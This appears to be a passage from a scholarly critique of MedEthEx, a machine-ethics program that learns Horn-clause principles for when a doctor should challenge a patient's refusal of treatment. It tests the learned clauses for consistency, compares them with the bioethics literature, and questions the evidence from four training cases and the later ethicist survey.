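The clauses in the conference paper consist of conditions called "favors", each of which specifies a duty, one of the two actions, and a number from 1 to 4 called the range. If the condition specifies the first action, the duty must favour that action by at least the range. If it specifies the second, the duty may favour that action by no more than the range. For example, a clause might require that nonmaleficence favour the first action by at least 1 and that autonomy favour the second by no more than 2.

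When a clause covers a negative example, the program specialises it by adding a condition or tightening an existing one. It looks for the least specific change that excludes the negative example, so that the clause loses as little coverage as possible. It therefore tries a floor of 1 before 2, and a cap of 3 before 2. If two specialisations do equally well, it takes the one that comes first in its list.

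### The five-case run

**Irrational fear.** The initial clause has no conditions, so it covers both (4, 4, –2) and (–4, –4, 2). The program needs a condition that only the first triple meets. Requiring a nonmaleficence differential of at least 1, the loosest minimum, is enough. The same minimum for beneficence would also work, and the program uses nonmaleficence only because it comes first in the list of duties. After one case, the rule is that an action supersedes another if it does better on nonmaleficence.

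**Religious refusal.** The negative example, (4, 4, –3), does better on nonmaleficence, so the rule wrongly covers it. It differs from the irrational fear case, (4, 4, –2), only in autonomy, so only a condition on autonomy can separate them. The program limits the autonomy lost to 2, because a limit of 3 would still cover the negative example and a limit of 1 would exclude the irrational fear case.

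The positive example, (–4, –4, 3), still has no clause to cover it, because it does badly on nonmaleficence. The program starts another clause and requires an autonomy differential of at least 3. The negative example from the irrational fear case, (–4, –4, 2), forces this floor, since it is identical except that its autonomy differential is 2. There are now two clauses:

- nonmaleficence favours the first action by at least 1, and autonomy favours the second by no more than 2; or
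- autonomy favours the first action by at least 3.

These clauses are already enough to decide the test case from Philosophy Now, another religious refusal of an antibiotic but with less at stake. In the order used here, its triple is (–2, –2, 3) with Accept first. The autonomy clause applies, so Accept supersedes Try Again. With the actions swapped, the triple is (2, 2, –3). The nonmaleficence clause does not apply because the autonomy lost exceeds 2, and neither does the autonomy clause. The program therefore advises the doctor to accept the refusal, as ethicists would. The program had not seen this case, but the autonomy clause does not depend on harm or benefit, so the result is the same even though both are smaller than in the training case.

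Neither clause covers the rumour case, (0, –2, 2), because nonmaleficence is neutral and the autonomy differential is only 2. Using the same procedure on the remaining cases, the program starts a third clause that requires an autonomy differential of at least 1. This excludes (0, 2, –2) and (4, 4, –3) but still covers (–4, –4, 2), which has the same autonomy differential as the rumour case. Limiting the loss of either nonmaleficence or beneficence would exclude it, and a limit of 3 on lost nonmaleficence comes first.

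In the chemotherapy case, the nonmaleficence clause already covers the positive example, (2, 2, –2). But the negative example, (–2, –2, 2), wrongly satisfies the clause for the rumour case. It differs from the rumour case's triple only in nonmaleficence, so that clause's cap on nonmaleficence has to fall from 3 to 1 to exclude it.

None of the first three clauses covers the facial growth case, (0, 4, –2), because surgery would prevent no harm. The program therefore starts a fourth clause, which requires a beneficence value of at least 3. A minimum of 2 would also cover the negative example from the rumour case, (0, 2, –2). The clause allows a loss of autonomy of at most 2, which excludes the negative example from the religious refusal, (4, 4, –3).

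The negative example from the facial growth case, (0, –4, 2), also gets into the rumour clause, from which it differs only in beneficence. That clause therefore gains a cap of 3 on lost beneficence. The run ends with four clauses, any one of which is enough for the first action to supersede the second:

1. nonmaleficence favours the first action by at least 1, and autonomy favours the second by no more than 2;
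2. autonomy favours the first action by at least 3;
3. autonomy favours the first action by at least 1, nonmaleficence favours the second by no more than 1, and beneficence favours the second by no more than 3;
4. beneficence favours the first action by at least 3, and autonomy favours the second by no more than 2.

The order of the list matters less here than it did after one case. If the program had started by capping beneficence in the rumour clause, it would have produced a different intermediate version but ended with the same two caps.

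Quinlan and Cameron-Jones use the term successive revision for this style of learning, in which each new example can make the program go back and repair an earlier clause. They consider it computationally demanding and, in practice, limited to tasks with a few carefully chosen examples. MedEthEx's task is of this kind. Their own program, FOIL, uses all the examples together. It finds a clause that covers some positive examples and no negative ones, sets the covered examples aside, and repeats this until no positive examples remain.

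### The journal version

The journal article replaces floors and caps with lower bounds. Each clause has one lower bound per duty, and a triple satisfies the clause if every differential is at or above its bound. A bound of –4 imposes no restriction, since no differential can be lower.

The article does not give a step-by-step run, but the team later described a procedure that produces clauses of this form. Its successor program, *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), learns principles for any domain through a dialogue with ethicists. One example is a car that can take control from its driver. In the first case, the driver changes lanes to avoid an object, and the car should not take control. The differentials for collision prevention, lane keeping and the driver's autonomy are (0, 0, 2), and the negative example is (0, 0, –2).

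GenEth starts with all three bounds at –2, the lowest possible value here, and raises them until they exclude the negative example. Raising the autonomy bound to –1 is enough, so GenEth stops there, even though the only positive example has a differential of 2. When an ethicist enters another case, GenEth returns to the most general principle and learns again from all the cases. If raising the bounds also excludes a positive example, GenEth starts another clause for that example.

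The four clauses in the journal article fit this pattern. The table lists each clause's bounds in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy, along with the negative examples the clause would cover if a bound were lowered by one.

| Training case | Lower bounds | What forces each bound |
|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal | (–4, –4, 3) | Autonomy 3: (–2, –2, 2) and (0, –4, 2) |
| Rumour | (–1, –3, –1) | Nonmaleficence –1: (–2, –2, 2); beneficence –3: (0, –4, 2); autonomy –1: (0, 2, –2) |
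| Chemotherapy | (1, –4, –2) | Nonmaleficence 1: (0, 2, –2) and (0, –4, 2); autonomy –2: (4, 4, –3) |
| Facial growth | (–4, 3, –2) | Beneficence 3: (0, 2, –2); autonomy –2: (4, 4, –3) |

Anderson and colleagues say that other sets of clauses could also cover the positive cases, and that theirs reflect the program's bias towards constraining as few duties as possible. But if a clause can contain only lower bounds, there are few alternatives. Any clause that covered two of the four cases would also cover a negative example, so each case needs its own clause. The examples also determine which duties each clause must constrain. The rumour clause needs all three bounds because each one excludes a negative example that the other two don't.

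The program could set the bounds at more than one level. The autonomy bound in the rumour clause, for example, could be anything from –1 to 2, and the program uses the lowest value. The level makes no difference for a patient's refusal, because the autonomy differential is then always 2 or 3 in one direction or the other.

Anderson and colleagues distinguish two ways a clause goes beyond its training case. The clause for the religious refusal extends only to triples at least as favourable as that case on every duty, which they regard as common sense. The other three clauses also cover triples that are less favourable than their training cases on at least one duty. The team call this somewhat speculative and justify it on the grounds that none of these triples is a known negative example. If one turned up, the program would modify the clause.

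Together the four clauses cover all 18 positive cases of the dilemma, including their own four training cases. Of the other 14, the religious refusal clause covers eight, the chemotherapy clause five and the rumour clause one. The facial growth clause adds only its own training case, though it also covers two cases that the chemotherapy clause covers.

### How the two versions differ

The journal version loses nothing by leaving out the irrational fear case. That case's triple, (4, 4, –2), satisfies the clause the program learned from the chemotherapy case, (2, 2, –2), and the other three cases already exclude its negative example. The two rules give the same advice on all 18 cases, whichever action comes first.

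They can disagree about triples that a patient's refusal never produces. In the rumour clause, the run above requires autonomy to favour the first action by at least 1, whereas the journal's bound of –1 allows autonomy to be neutral or to favour the second action by up to 1. Caps are also ambiguous when a duty favours the first action. Autonomy would then clearly meet a lower bound of –2, but a condition that it favour the second action by no more than 2 could be read as excluding that case.

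## What the learned principle says and where it fails to decide

Anderson and colleagues translate the four clauses into one English principle. A health worker should challenge a patient's decision if it is not fully autonomous and there is either any violation of nonmaleficence or a severe violation of beneficence. Otherwise the health worker should accept the refusal. Challenging a decision here means only trying again to change the patient's mind. On the team's scale, any harm the treatment would have prevented counts as a violation of nonmaleficence, but only a significant lost benefit counts as a severe violation of beneficence.

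Under this principle, a fully autonomous refusal should be accepted, even if it will probably lead to the patient's death. Harm and benefit matter only if the decision is not fully autonomous, for example because it rests on a false belief or an irrational fear. In that case, any preventable harm is enough reason to try again to change the patient's mind. The size of the benefit can therefore change the advice only in the three of 18 possible cases where the decision is not fully autonomous and the treatment would prevent no harm.

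### The principle and the 18 cases

The English principle contains none of the numbers in the clauses, so it is worth checking that the two agree. Any one of the journal version's clauses, named here after their training cases, is enough:

- religious refusal: autonomy is at least 3;
- rumour: nonmaleficence is at least –1, beneficence at least –3 and autonomy at least –1;
- chemotherapy: nonmaleficence is at least 1 and autonomy at least –2;
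- facial growth: beneficence is at least 3 and autonomy at least –2.

The table applies them to every case. Each triple gives the advised action's levels minus the other action's, in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Fully autonomous? | Harm the treatment would prevent | Improvement in quality of life | Advice | Triple | Clauses satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | None | Accept | (0, 0, 3) | Religious refusal, rumour |
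| Yes | None | Some | Accept | (0, –2, 3) | Religious refusal, rumour |
| Yes | None | Significant | Accept | (0, –4, 3) | Religious refusal |
| Yes | Some | None | Accept | (–2, 0, 3) | Religious refusal |
| Yes | Some | Some | Accept | (–2, –2, 3) | Religious refusal |
| Yes | Some | Significant | Accept | (–2, –4, 3) | Religious refusal |
| Yes | Severe | None | Accept | (–4, 0, 3) | Religious refusal |
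| Yes | Severe | Some | Accept | (–4, –2, 3) | Religious refusal |
| Yes | Severe | Significant | Accept | (–4, –4, 3) | Religious refusal |
| No | None | None | Accept | (0, 0, 2) | Rumour |
| No | None | Some | Accept | (0, –2, 2) | Rumour |
| No | None | Significant | Try Again | (0, 4, –2) | Facial growth |
| No | Some | None | Try Again | (2, 0, –2) | Chemotherapy |
| No | Some | Some | Try Again | (2, 2, –2) | Chemotherapy |
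| No | Some | Significant | Try Again | (2, 4, –2) | Chemotherapy, facial growth |
| No | Severe | None | Try Again | (4, 0, –2) | Chemotherapy |
| No | Severe | Some | Try Again | (4, 2, –2) | Chemotherapy |
| No | Severe | Significant | Try Again | (4, 4, –2) | Chemotherapy, facial growth |

Under the clauses, accepting the refusal is preferable in 11 cases and trying again in seven, and the English principle gives the same result in every case. Swapping the two actions in any case produces a triple that satisfies none of the clauses, so exactly one action is preferable in each case.

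The English principle therefore accurately summarizes what the clauses imply for a patient's refusal, but it is not a translation of them. It describes a health worker, a patient and a decision that may not be fully autonomous, whereas the clauses contain only differences between numbers and apply to any two actions that someone has scored on the same three duties.

### From a case to a piece of advice

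To advise on a case, the program searches for an action that supersedes all the others. When there are only two actions, it tests the clauses on the differentials twice, once with Accept as the first action and once with Try Again as the first.

Suppose a patient refuses a drug because she wrongly believes it is addictive. The drug would prevent some harm but would not otherwise improve her life. Accepting her refusal scores –1 on nonmaleficence, 0 on beneficence and +1 on autonomy, and trying again to change her mind scores +1, 0 and –1. Subtracting the scores for trying again from those for accepting gives the triple (–2, 0, 2). This satisfies none of the clauses, because the autonomy differential is too low for the religious refusal clause, the nonmaleficence differential is too low for the rumour and chemotherapy clauses, and the beneficence differential is too low for the facial growth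 clause. Reversing the subtraction gives (2, 0, –2), which satisfies the chemotherapy clause, so the program would advise the doctor to try again.

It also gives the user a justification. In this example, the justification could be that the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and that accepting it would allow preventable harm. A doctor who disagreed could then ask whether the patient's belief is false or the harm is likely, which would be harder if the program returned only a score.

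### Pairs of actions that each supersede the other

Outside the 18 cases, the clauses can imply that each action supersedes the other. With differentials of (1, –3, 0), for example, the first action does slightly better on nonmaleficence and much worse on beneficence, and the two are equal on autonomy. This satisfies the chemotherapy clause, so the first action supersedes the second. Swapping the actions gives (–1, 3, 0), which satisfies the facial growth clause, so the second action also supersedes the first. Both triples also satisfy the rumour clause.

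In a constructed medical example, a patient would accept either of two treatments but cannot have both. One would prevent some harm, and the other would significantly improve her quality of life. Neither choice goes against her wishes, so autonomy is neutral. The treatment that prevents harm scores +1 on nonmaleficence and –2 on beneficence, and the other scores –1 and +2. The triple is (2, –4, 0), and again each action supersedes the other, this time through the chemotherapy and facial growth clauses alone.

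Anderson and colleagues do not report how often this happens, but one can count it from their clauses. Of the 729 possible triples, 151 satisfy a clause in both directions, or about 21 per cent. They are distributed as follows:

| Autonomy differential | Triples | Triples with two winners |
|---|---|---|
| –4, –3, 3 or 4 | 324 | 0 |
| –2 or 2 | 162 | 46 |
| –1, 0 or 1 | 243 | 105 |
| Total | 729 | 151 |

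The principle supports at least one of the two actions for every triple of duty differentials, but for some triples it supports both. Each autonomy differential can occur with 81 combinations of the other two. When the autonomy differential is 0, 58 of the 81 combinations satisfy a clause supporting the first action and, by symmetry, 58 satisfy one supporting the second, so 58 + 58 – 81 = 35 satisfy clauses supporting both. The overlap is also 35 when the autonomy differential is 1 or –1. When it is 2 or –2, 58 combinations satisfy a clause supporting the action that autonomy favours and 46 satisfy one supporting the other, so the overlap is 23. When it is at least 3 in either direction, the religious refusal clause supports the action that autonomy favours, and no clause supports the other.

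Some of the 151 triples should be easy to decide. If two actions have identical levels, the triple is (0, 0, 0), which satisfies the rumour clause, so each action is ethically preferable to the other. In 30 other triples, one action is at least as good as the other on every duty and better on at least one, yet the worse action also supersedes the better one. For example, if the only difference between two actions is that one is better by 2 on beneficence, the worse action's triple is (0, –2, 0), which is within all three of the rumour clause's bounds. The remaining 120 triples involve a real conflict between duties.

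There are two main causes. The rumour clause allows small losses on all three duties, so when two actions differ little enough, it favours each over the other. This accounts for 63 of the 151 triples. The chemotherapy clause sets no condition on beneficence and the facial growth clause sets none on nonmaleficence, so they favour opposite actions when one action is better on nonmaleficence, the other is better by at least 3 on beneficence, and autonomy differs by no more than 2. This accounts for 80 triples, six of which are also among the 63. In the other 14, the rumour clause favours one action and either the chemotherapy or the facial growth clause favours the other.

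The conflict between harm and benefit stems from the dilemma the team chose. When a patient refuses treatment, nonmaleficence and beneficence never favour opposite actions, so the program could not learn from ethicists' verdicts on refusals which duty should take priority. The clauses could be repaired in either of two ways without changing any of the 18 verdicts on refusals. If the facial growth clause also required a nonmaleficence differential of at least 0, the principle would favour the treatment that prevents harm in the example above. If the chemotherapy clause instead required a beneficence differential of at least 0, the principle would favour the treatment that improves the patient's life.

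### What the consistency check covers

These results seem to conflict with the team's claim that Horn clauses let them "automatically confirm a decision principle's consistency" across all cases. Whether the claim is correct depends on what consistency means and which cases count.

The four clauses are consistent in the inductive logic programming sense, because they cover no negative training example. They also meet the stricter requirement of identifying exactly one preferable action in each of the 18 cases, so the claim is true if "all cases" means those 18. However, the team also describe all 729 triples as the possible three-duty cases, and for some of these the clauses do not identify a single preferable action.

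A check for logical contradiction would not find the problem, because every learned clause concludes that one action supersedes another and none concludes that an action does not. A set of such clauses can never contradict itself. A programmer would have to add a rule that supersedes(A1, A2) and supersedes(A2, A1) cannot both be true, so that two winners count as a contradiction. This rule can be written in the same language, because a Horn clause may have an empty "then" part, which means that its conditions cannot all be true. With the rule added, a program could check all 729 triples instantly and would find the 151 failures.

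The failure matters because consistency is one of the team's own tests of an ethical theory. If each of two actions is ethically preferable to the other, each should be both chosen and avoided. The team criticised Ross's list of duties, taken on its own, for the same inconsistency. Ross's defence is that a prima facie duty is not a final verdict, but this does not work for *supersedes*, which is supposed to give the final verdict.

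Anderson and colleagues' procedure outputs the action that supersedes all others, but they do not specify what the adviser does when two actions each supersede the other. If the program stopped at the first such action it found, its advice would depend on which action the user entered first. It could instead report that the principle does not decide the case and leave the choice to the user, as the team recommends for questions on which ethicists disagree.

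None of this affects the advice on a patient's refusal, and the team limit their English principle to that type of dilemma. But they planned to test whether the learned principle works in other dilemmas involving the same three duties, and the 151 triples show where it would need more training. For example, an ethicist could enter the comparison in which one action is better by 2 on beneficence and the two are otherwise equal. To exclude the worse action but keep the original rumour case, the program would have to raise the rumour clause's autonomy bound from –1 to at least 1, then add another clause to cover the better action.

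Raising that bound to 1 without adding a clause would reduce the number of triples with two winners from 151 to 108, and an action would no longer supersede an identical one. But five triples would then have no winner. That is correct for one of them, the triple for two identical actions. In the other four, the actions differ only on beneficence, by 1 or 2, so the better action should win.

### Whether the principle was new

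The Andersons later wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had stated this principle explicitly before. They conceded that it was implicit in the judgments ethicists agree on, but they considered it significant that a machine could discover it. They offered the discovery as evidence that machine learning can find new principles in ethics.

The concession weakens the claim considerably. The verdicts on the cases came from the team's own ethicist and from the philosophers Buchanan and Brock, so the program contributed a compact rule that fits those verdicts. A person with the table of 18 cases could write the same rule in a few minutes. Still, moral philosophers often agree about cases without agreeing on a principle that explains them, and an explicit principle is easier to test and criticise. The claim is more interesting as a question about the literature on refusal of treatment, where writers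 had been asking for decades how a patient's state of mind and the danger of the decision should combine.

Buchanan and Brock's sliding scale for competence is the most obvious predecessor. On this scale, a patient needs only minimal competence to make a choice if others judge its balance of risks and benefits to be substantially better than that of the alternatives, and a high level of competence if they judge it to be substantially worse. Culver and Gert (1990), in *The Inadequacy of Incompetence*, quote the central passages from pages 51 to 53 of Buchanan and Brock's book, *Deciding for Others*. Those pages are among the ten that Anderson and colleagues cite. An article version of the book appeared in 1986, twenty years before MedEthEx.

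The course notes *Capacity and the competent patient* paraphrase the idea in words even closer to the learned principle. When severe harm is likely, a patient has to show a high level of understanding and reasoning for a refusal "to be unquestioned". A doctor should therefore question a dangerous refusal that rests on poor understanding, which is most of what the program learned.

Others made similar proposals before Buchanan and Brock. Culver and Gert trace them to a 1977 article by Roth, Meisel and Lidz and to the bioethicist James Drane, who published a three-level scale in 1985. For a safe and effective treatment, Drane requires only that the patient be aware of the situation and assent. If the diagnosis is doubtful, or the treatment is somewhat dangerous or has alternatives, the patient must understand the options and decide on that basis. If the patient's decision is itself dangerous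 and seems irrational, the patient must give reasons that connect the medical issues with his or her own values.

These scales determine whether a patient is competent to decide, and therefore whether someone else may take over the decision. MedEthEx takes the patient's competence as given and determines only whether the doctor should try again to persuade the patient. Buchanan and Brock also demand more of the patient as the danger grows, whereas the program applies the same three conditions for full autonomy whatever is at stake. Finally, Buchanan and Brock weigh risks and benefits together as a net balance, while the learned principle sets a lower threshold for harm than for benefit.

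The fixed standard avoids an objection that Culver and Gert raise against the sliding scales. They argue that competence is an attribute of the patient and should not change just because the illness gets worse or the patient refuses instead of consenting. In one of their examples, two doctors agree about everything they observe in a patient, including his reason for refusing further tests, but disagree about how dangerous his condition is. On Drane's scale, one doctor must call him competent and the other incompetent. In MedEthEx, the two doctors could enter the same level for autonomy and different levels for nonmaleficence. If the patient's decision was not fully autonomous, they might still get different advice, but it would be clear from the levels they entered that they disagreed only about the danger.

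Culver and Gert's view also keeps the patient's state of mind separate from the stakes. They hold that a doctor may overrule even a competent patient if the refusal is seriously irrational, meaning that it will lead to death or serious and permanent injury without a compensating benefit to anyone. They describe a severely depressed man who wants to live but refuses electroconvulsive therapy out of dread. He knows that the treatment will probably cure him, that its risks are slight, and that without it he has a 20 to 30 per cent chance of dying. He calls his own fear stupid. In MedEthEx, an irrational fear makes his decision less than fully autonomous, and a cure would improve his life significantly, so the doctor should try again to change his mind, regardless of how the risk of death is scored. If he still refuses, Culver and Gert would allow the doctor to treat him anyway. MedEthEx doesn't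 include treating a patient over his refusal among its actions, so its principle can't be compared with their view on this point.

The general idea behind the learned principle was therefore well established, and part of it was in the pages from which the team took their verdicts. Its application to trying again to persuade a patient seems to be new, as do the exact thresholds. Any preventable harm is enough to justify another attempt, but a benefit must be significant. Earlier writers had little reason to state the thresholds in this form, because they depend on the team's division of harm and benefit into "some" and "severe" or "significant".

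The older debate over whether riskier decisions should require greater decision-making ability also remains unsettled. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications arguing for or against this requirement. Only 22 supported it, mostly for its intuitive appeal and practical merits, while opponents worried mainly about paternalism. Ethicists may agree more easily on when a doctor should try again to change a patient's mind, since the patient can still refuse, but that agreement does not extend to Buchanan and Brock's theory connecting competence with risk.

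## What four training cases can show

MedEthEx learned its principle from four of the 18 possible cases, and the principle then gave the right advice in the other 14. Anderson and colleagues take this result as support for their whole approach to computing ethics. Tossing a coin for each case would get all 14 right only once in 16,384 attempts on average. But how strongly the result supports the approach depends on who decided which answers were right, and on how many of the 14 already followed from the four training cases.

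### Where the right answers came from

The answers came from Buchanan and Brock and from the project's own ethicist, presumably Susan Anderson. Anderson and colleagues say this ethicist's views reflect "a general consensus", but they don't describe any survey of other ethicists.

Buchanan and Brock did not judge the 18 cases, so the team had to extrapolate from their discussion of competence.

In 2007 the Andersons wrote that they had taken the answers from Buchanan and Brock's discussion of similar cases and had assumed that bioethicists agree on them. In the same article, they wrote that the consensus of ethicists had verified the program's answers in the 14 remaining cases. These statements are hard to reconcile, because if the team only assumed a consensus, they had not verified the answers by asking ethicists. The experiment tested whether a program could use a few judgments from one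 set to reproduce the rest, and the people who chose the examples also supplied the answers used to check the program.

### Twelve answers that need no learning

If a doctor should accept a fully autonomous refusal that will probably lead to death, the doctor should also accept one when less is at stake. This inference relies on dominance, the assumption that a preferred action stays preferred if the differentials shift further in its favour. The journal version's clauses include this assumption because they contain only lower bounds.

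Dominance alone, without a learning program, extends the four verdicts to 12 of the other 14 cases:

| Training case | Further cases it settles | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Religious refusal | 8 | All other fully autonomous refusals |
| Rumour | 1 | Not fully autonomous, with neither harm nor benefit at stake |
| Chemotherapy | 3 | Not fully autonomous, with both harm and benefit at stake and at least one of them at the higher level |
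| Facial growth | 0 | Two cases follow from it, but both also follow from the chemotherapy case |

In both remaining cases, the patient's decision is not fully autonomous, and treatment would prevent harm without improving quality of life. The harm is moderate ("some") in one case and severe in the other. The woman who refuses a drug because she wrongly believes it is addictive is an example of the milder case.

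With Try Again first, the triples for these cases are (2, 0, –2) and (4, 0, –2), in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy. Both have lower beneficence values than the chemotherapy case, (2, 2, –2), and the facial growth case, (0, 4, –2). With Accept first, both have lower nonmaleficence values than the rumour case and lower autonomy values than the religious refusal. Dominance therefore supports neither action. The extra case in the conference paper, in which a patient has an irrational fear of antibiotics, does not help, because that patient stands to lose a benefit as well as suffer harm. Patients stand to lose a benefit in every other training case in which the treatment would prevent harm, too.

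Dominance does connect the two open cases. If some harm is enough reason to try again, so is severe harm. Anyone who accepts dominance and the four training verdicts therefore has three possible sets of answers to choose from instead of 16,384: the doctor should try again in both open cases, only when the harm is severe, or in neither.

### Rival principles that fit the same cases

MedEthEx advises trying again in both open cases because it prefers to constrain as few duties as possible. The clause it learned from the chemotherapy case requires a nonmaleficence differential of at least 1 and an autonomy differential of at least –2. It ignores beneficence, even though the cancer patient would lose a benefit too. A rival clause could require both:

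nonmaleficence ≥ 1, beneficence ≥ 1 and autonomy ≥ –2.

This clause covers the chemotherapy case and none of the four negative examples. The example (4, 4, –3) fails its autonomy condition, and (0, 2, –2), (–2, –2, 2) and (0, –4, 2) fail its nonmaleficence condition. The rival clause and the other three learned clauses are therefore together complete and consistent for the training data. With the rival clause, the program would have no preferred action in the two open cases. If the clause were used in an English principle that tells the doctor to accept whenever there is no reason to try again, the doctor would accept in both.

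Another rule that fits the training cases treats harm and benefit alike. It counts some harm or some benefit as one point, and severe harm or significant benefit as two. If the decision is not fully autonomous, the doctor should try again when the points add up to at least two.

All three principles accept every fully autonomous refusal. The table compares them on the other nine cases, with the rival clause in its English form:

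| Harm at stake | Benefit at stake | What settles the case | Learned principle | Harm needs a benefit too | Equal points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Dominance | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| None | Some | Training | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| None | Significant | Training | Try Again | Try Again | Try Again |
| Some | None | Open | Try Again | Accept | Accept |
| Some | Some | Training | Try Again | Try Again | Try Again |
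| Some | Significant | Dominance | Try Again | Try Again | Try Again |
| Severe | None | Open | Try Again | Accept | Try Again |
| Severe | Some | Dominance | Try Again | Try Again | Try Again |
| Severe | Significant | Dominance | Try Again | Try Again | Try Again |

The training data thus show only that some harm is enough to justify another attempt when the patient would also lose some benefit, not that a violation of nonmaleficence is always enough.

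This also weakens a justification that the team later recommended. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, propose that a system justify an action by analogy with the case that produced the relevant clause. For the woman who wrongly believes her drug is addictive, that case would be the cancer patient's. But he would lose a benefit and she would not, and the training cases don't show whether this difference matters.

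The program's advice in the two open cases is probably right. If a patient risks severe harm because of a false belief, few people would object to talking with the patient again, and the argument for doing so is still good when the harm is smaller. But this is a separate moral judgment about those cases, and it does not follow from the four examples.

### Whether the result supports Ross

Anderson and colleagues say that the learned principle confirms Ross's view that violating nonmaleficence is more serious than violating beneficence. Susan Anderson repeated this claim in a published discussion, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021).

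The greater weight on harm shows up in a single comparison. In the rumour case, the patient would lose some benefit but suffer no preventable harm, and the doctor should accept the refusal. If the patient would instead suffer some harm but lose no benefit, the doctor should try again under the principle. This second case is one of the two open cases, so no training example supports treating it differently from the rumour case.

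The rival principles conflict with Ross's view. Under the points rule, harm and benefit count equally. Under the rule that harm needs a benefit too, benefit counts for more, because a significant benefit is enough by itself and severe harm is not. All three principles fit the four training verdicts, so those verdicts cannot show that Ross was right. The team's verdict on the mirror case does favour his view, but that support comes from an ethicist's intuition, and the program adds nothing to it.

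That intuition is not independent evidence either, since the team had adopted Ross's general approach before training the program. In 2007 the Andersons also argued in the other direction, supporting the principle with Ross's claim that harming is worse than not helping. If the principle is credible partly because it agrees with Ross, that agreement cannot also be new evidence for his view.

Ross's claim also concerns a different comparison, between harming someone and failing to help them. A doctor who accepts a patient's refusal of treatment does not cause the illness. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) describes a nearly identical principle for Nao, a humanoid robot that reminds patients to take their medication. The robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever doing otherwise "would fail to prevent harm" or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare.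 Both conditions describe failures to help. Even if the principle is correct, it shows at most that preventing harm matters more than providing a benefit. A utilitarian who gives extra weight to suffering could agree with that and still reject Ross's distinction between harming and not helping.

### In defence of a small training set

The Andersons called the experiment a proof of concept, and it succeeded as one. The program turned a few verdicts into a rule that people can read, and the rule gives sensible advice in all 18 cases. Anderson and colleagues conclude more ambitiously that a decision procedure for several duties is possible "at least in a constrained domain". This is fair if the domain consists of these 18 cases, although dominance decides most of them.

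The small number of examples is not a fault in itself. A good teacher chooses examples close to the line between one answer and the other, since these settle the most other cases. Using verdicts and dominance, the team's four examples settle 16 of the 18 cases, including the four themselves, compared with an average of 9.7 for four cases drawn at random.

If the team had replaced the chemotherapy case with one involving some harm and no benefit, and entered Try Again as the right answer, dominance would have settled all 18 cases. Given the team's verdicts, this is the only set of four that does so, and no smaller set can. The program would have learned the same four clauses, but the claim that any preventable harm is enough would then have rested on an ethicist's verdict. However, carefully chosen examples are little guide to how the program would do with cases in the order a hospital happened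 to meet them.

The team's other defence is that the program can modify a clause when a new case contradicts it. They recommend developing more cases to check the principle, and the two open cases would have been a natural place to start.

Correcting the program can take more than one step, though. Suppose ethicists decided that a doctor should accept the refusal when only some harm is at stake. The program would have to raise the beneficence bound in the chemotherapy clause to 1, which produces the rival clause above. It would also need a new clause in favour of accepting. The least restrictive clause that fits requires beneficence and autonomy differentials of at least –1 and sets no condition on nonmaleficence. With that clause, the program would advise the doctor to accept the refusal even when the harm was severe, until an ethicist noticed and entered that case as well.

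When an adviser program covers only 18 cases, a person can check them all after every change. Mistakes could matter more in a robot that acts on the principle by itself. The version of the principle in *Robot Be Good* also omits the condition that the patient's decision not be fully autonomous, so the robot can override the wishes of a patient who fully understands the situation because of a possible harm.

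### The test against other ethicists

In 2007 the Andersons planned to test the program by adapting a proposal from Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser for a moral version of Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. In that proposal, an evaluator reads pairs of descriptions, one of a person's behaviour in a dilemma and one of a machine's. The machine fails if the evaluator judges it the less moral of the two significantly more often than the person. The Andersons thought ordinary human behaviour was too low a standard, so they planned to compare the program's decisions, and the principles used to justify them, with those of a trained ethicist.

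Anderson and Anderson reported a test of this kind seven years later, in their paper on GenEth, the successor program. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, responding to a refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60 per cent of the questions were training cases. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 matched the system's, or about 88 per cent.

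One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 instances (about 85 per cent). Anderson and Anderson point out that a majority agreed with the system on every question, which they take as evidence of a consensus. But the 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 questions, with at most two on any one, so six questions must have had two dissenters and five must have had one. On the questions with two dissenters, the four outside ethicists were evenly divided, and the project's ethicist made the majority 3 to 2.

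Treatment refusal, the dilemma for which the team built MedEthEx, drew the most disagreement of the four domains. Anderson and Anderson attribute the disagreement to the dilemma's ethical sensitivity and consider treatment refusal a less likely setting for an autonomous system. Yet in the 2021 discussion, Susan Anderson says that in this dilemma "the ethics is clear", and the team had chosen medicine partly because medical ethicists tend to agree. The disagreement in the test casts some doubt on the consensus that the team had assumed for the 18 cases.

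This may not have been a test of the principle that MedEthEx learned. GenEth and MedEthEx each had four training cases for the same dilemma. But the paper includes neither the principle that GenEth used for refusals nor the questions about them, so it is unclear whether the ethicists judged the two open cases. The Andersons had also planned to compare principles, but the test compared only the choice of action.

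Anderson and Anderson believe they could raise the level of agreement by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. This might work, but it would also make the test easier. Ethicists can disagree about whether a patient's fear is irrational, how serious a harm is, and how to balance the duties. A question that gave the answers to the first two would test only the balancing.

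## Whether the duty scales are arbitrary

MedEthEx learns from scores that its designers gave each duty, on a scale from –2 to +2. They could have used three levels or ten, and a sceptic can ask why the step from +1 to +2 should be as large as the step from 0 to +1, or why a 2 on one duty should be comparable with a 2 on another. If a different scale would have led to different advice, the learned principle partly reflects the choice of scale and not only the ethicists' verdicts.

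The Andersons' description of their method gives some reason to suspect that the scales are arbitrary. In a 2011 passage quoted in Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* (2018), the Andersons wrote that they learned from ethicists' intuitions how far actions satisfied or violated the duties "within the range stipulated". The ethicists thus picked levels from a range that was already set. They also gave the verdicts, so an ethicist who knew which action should be preferred could, even unintentionally, pick levels that made the verdict easy to explain.

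### What subtraction takes for granted

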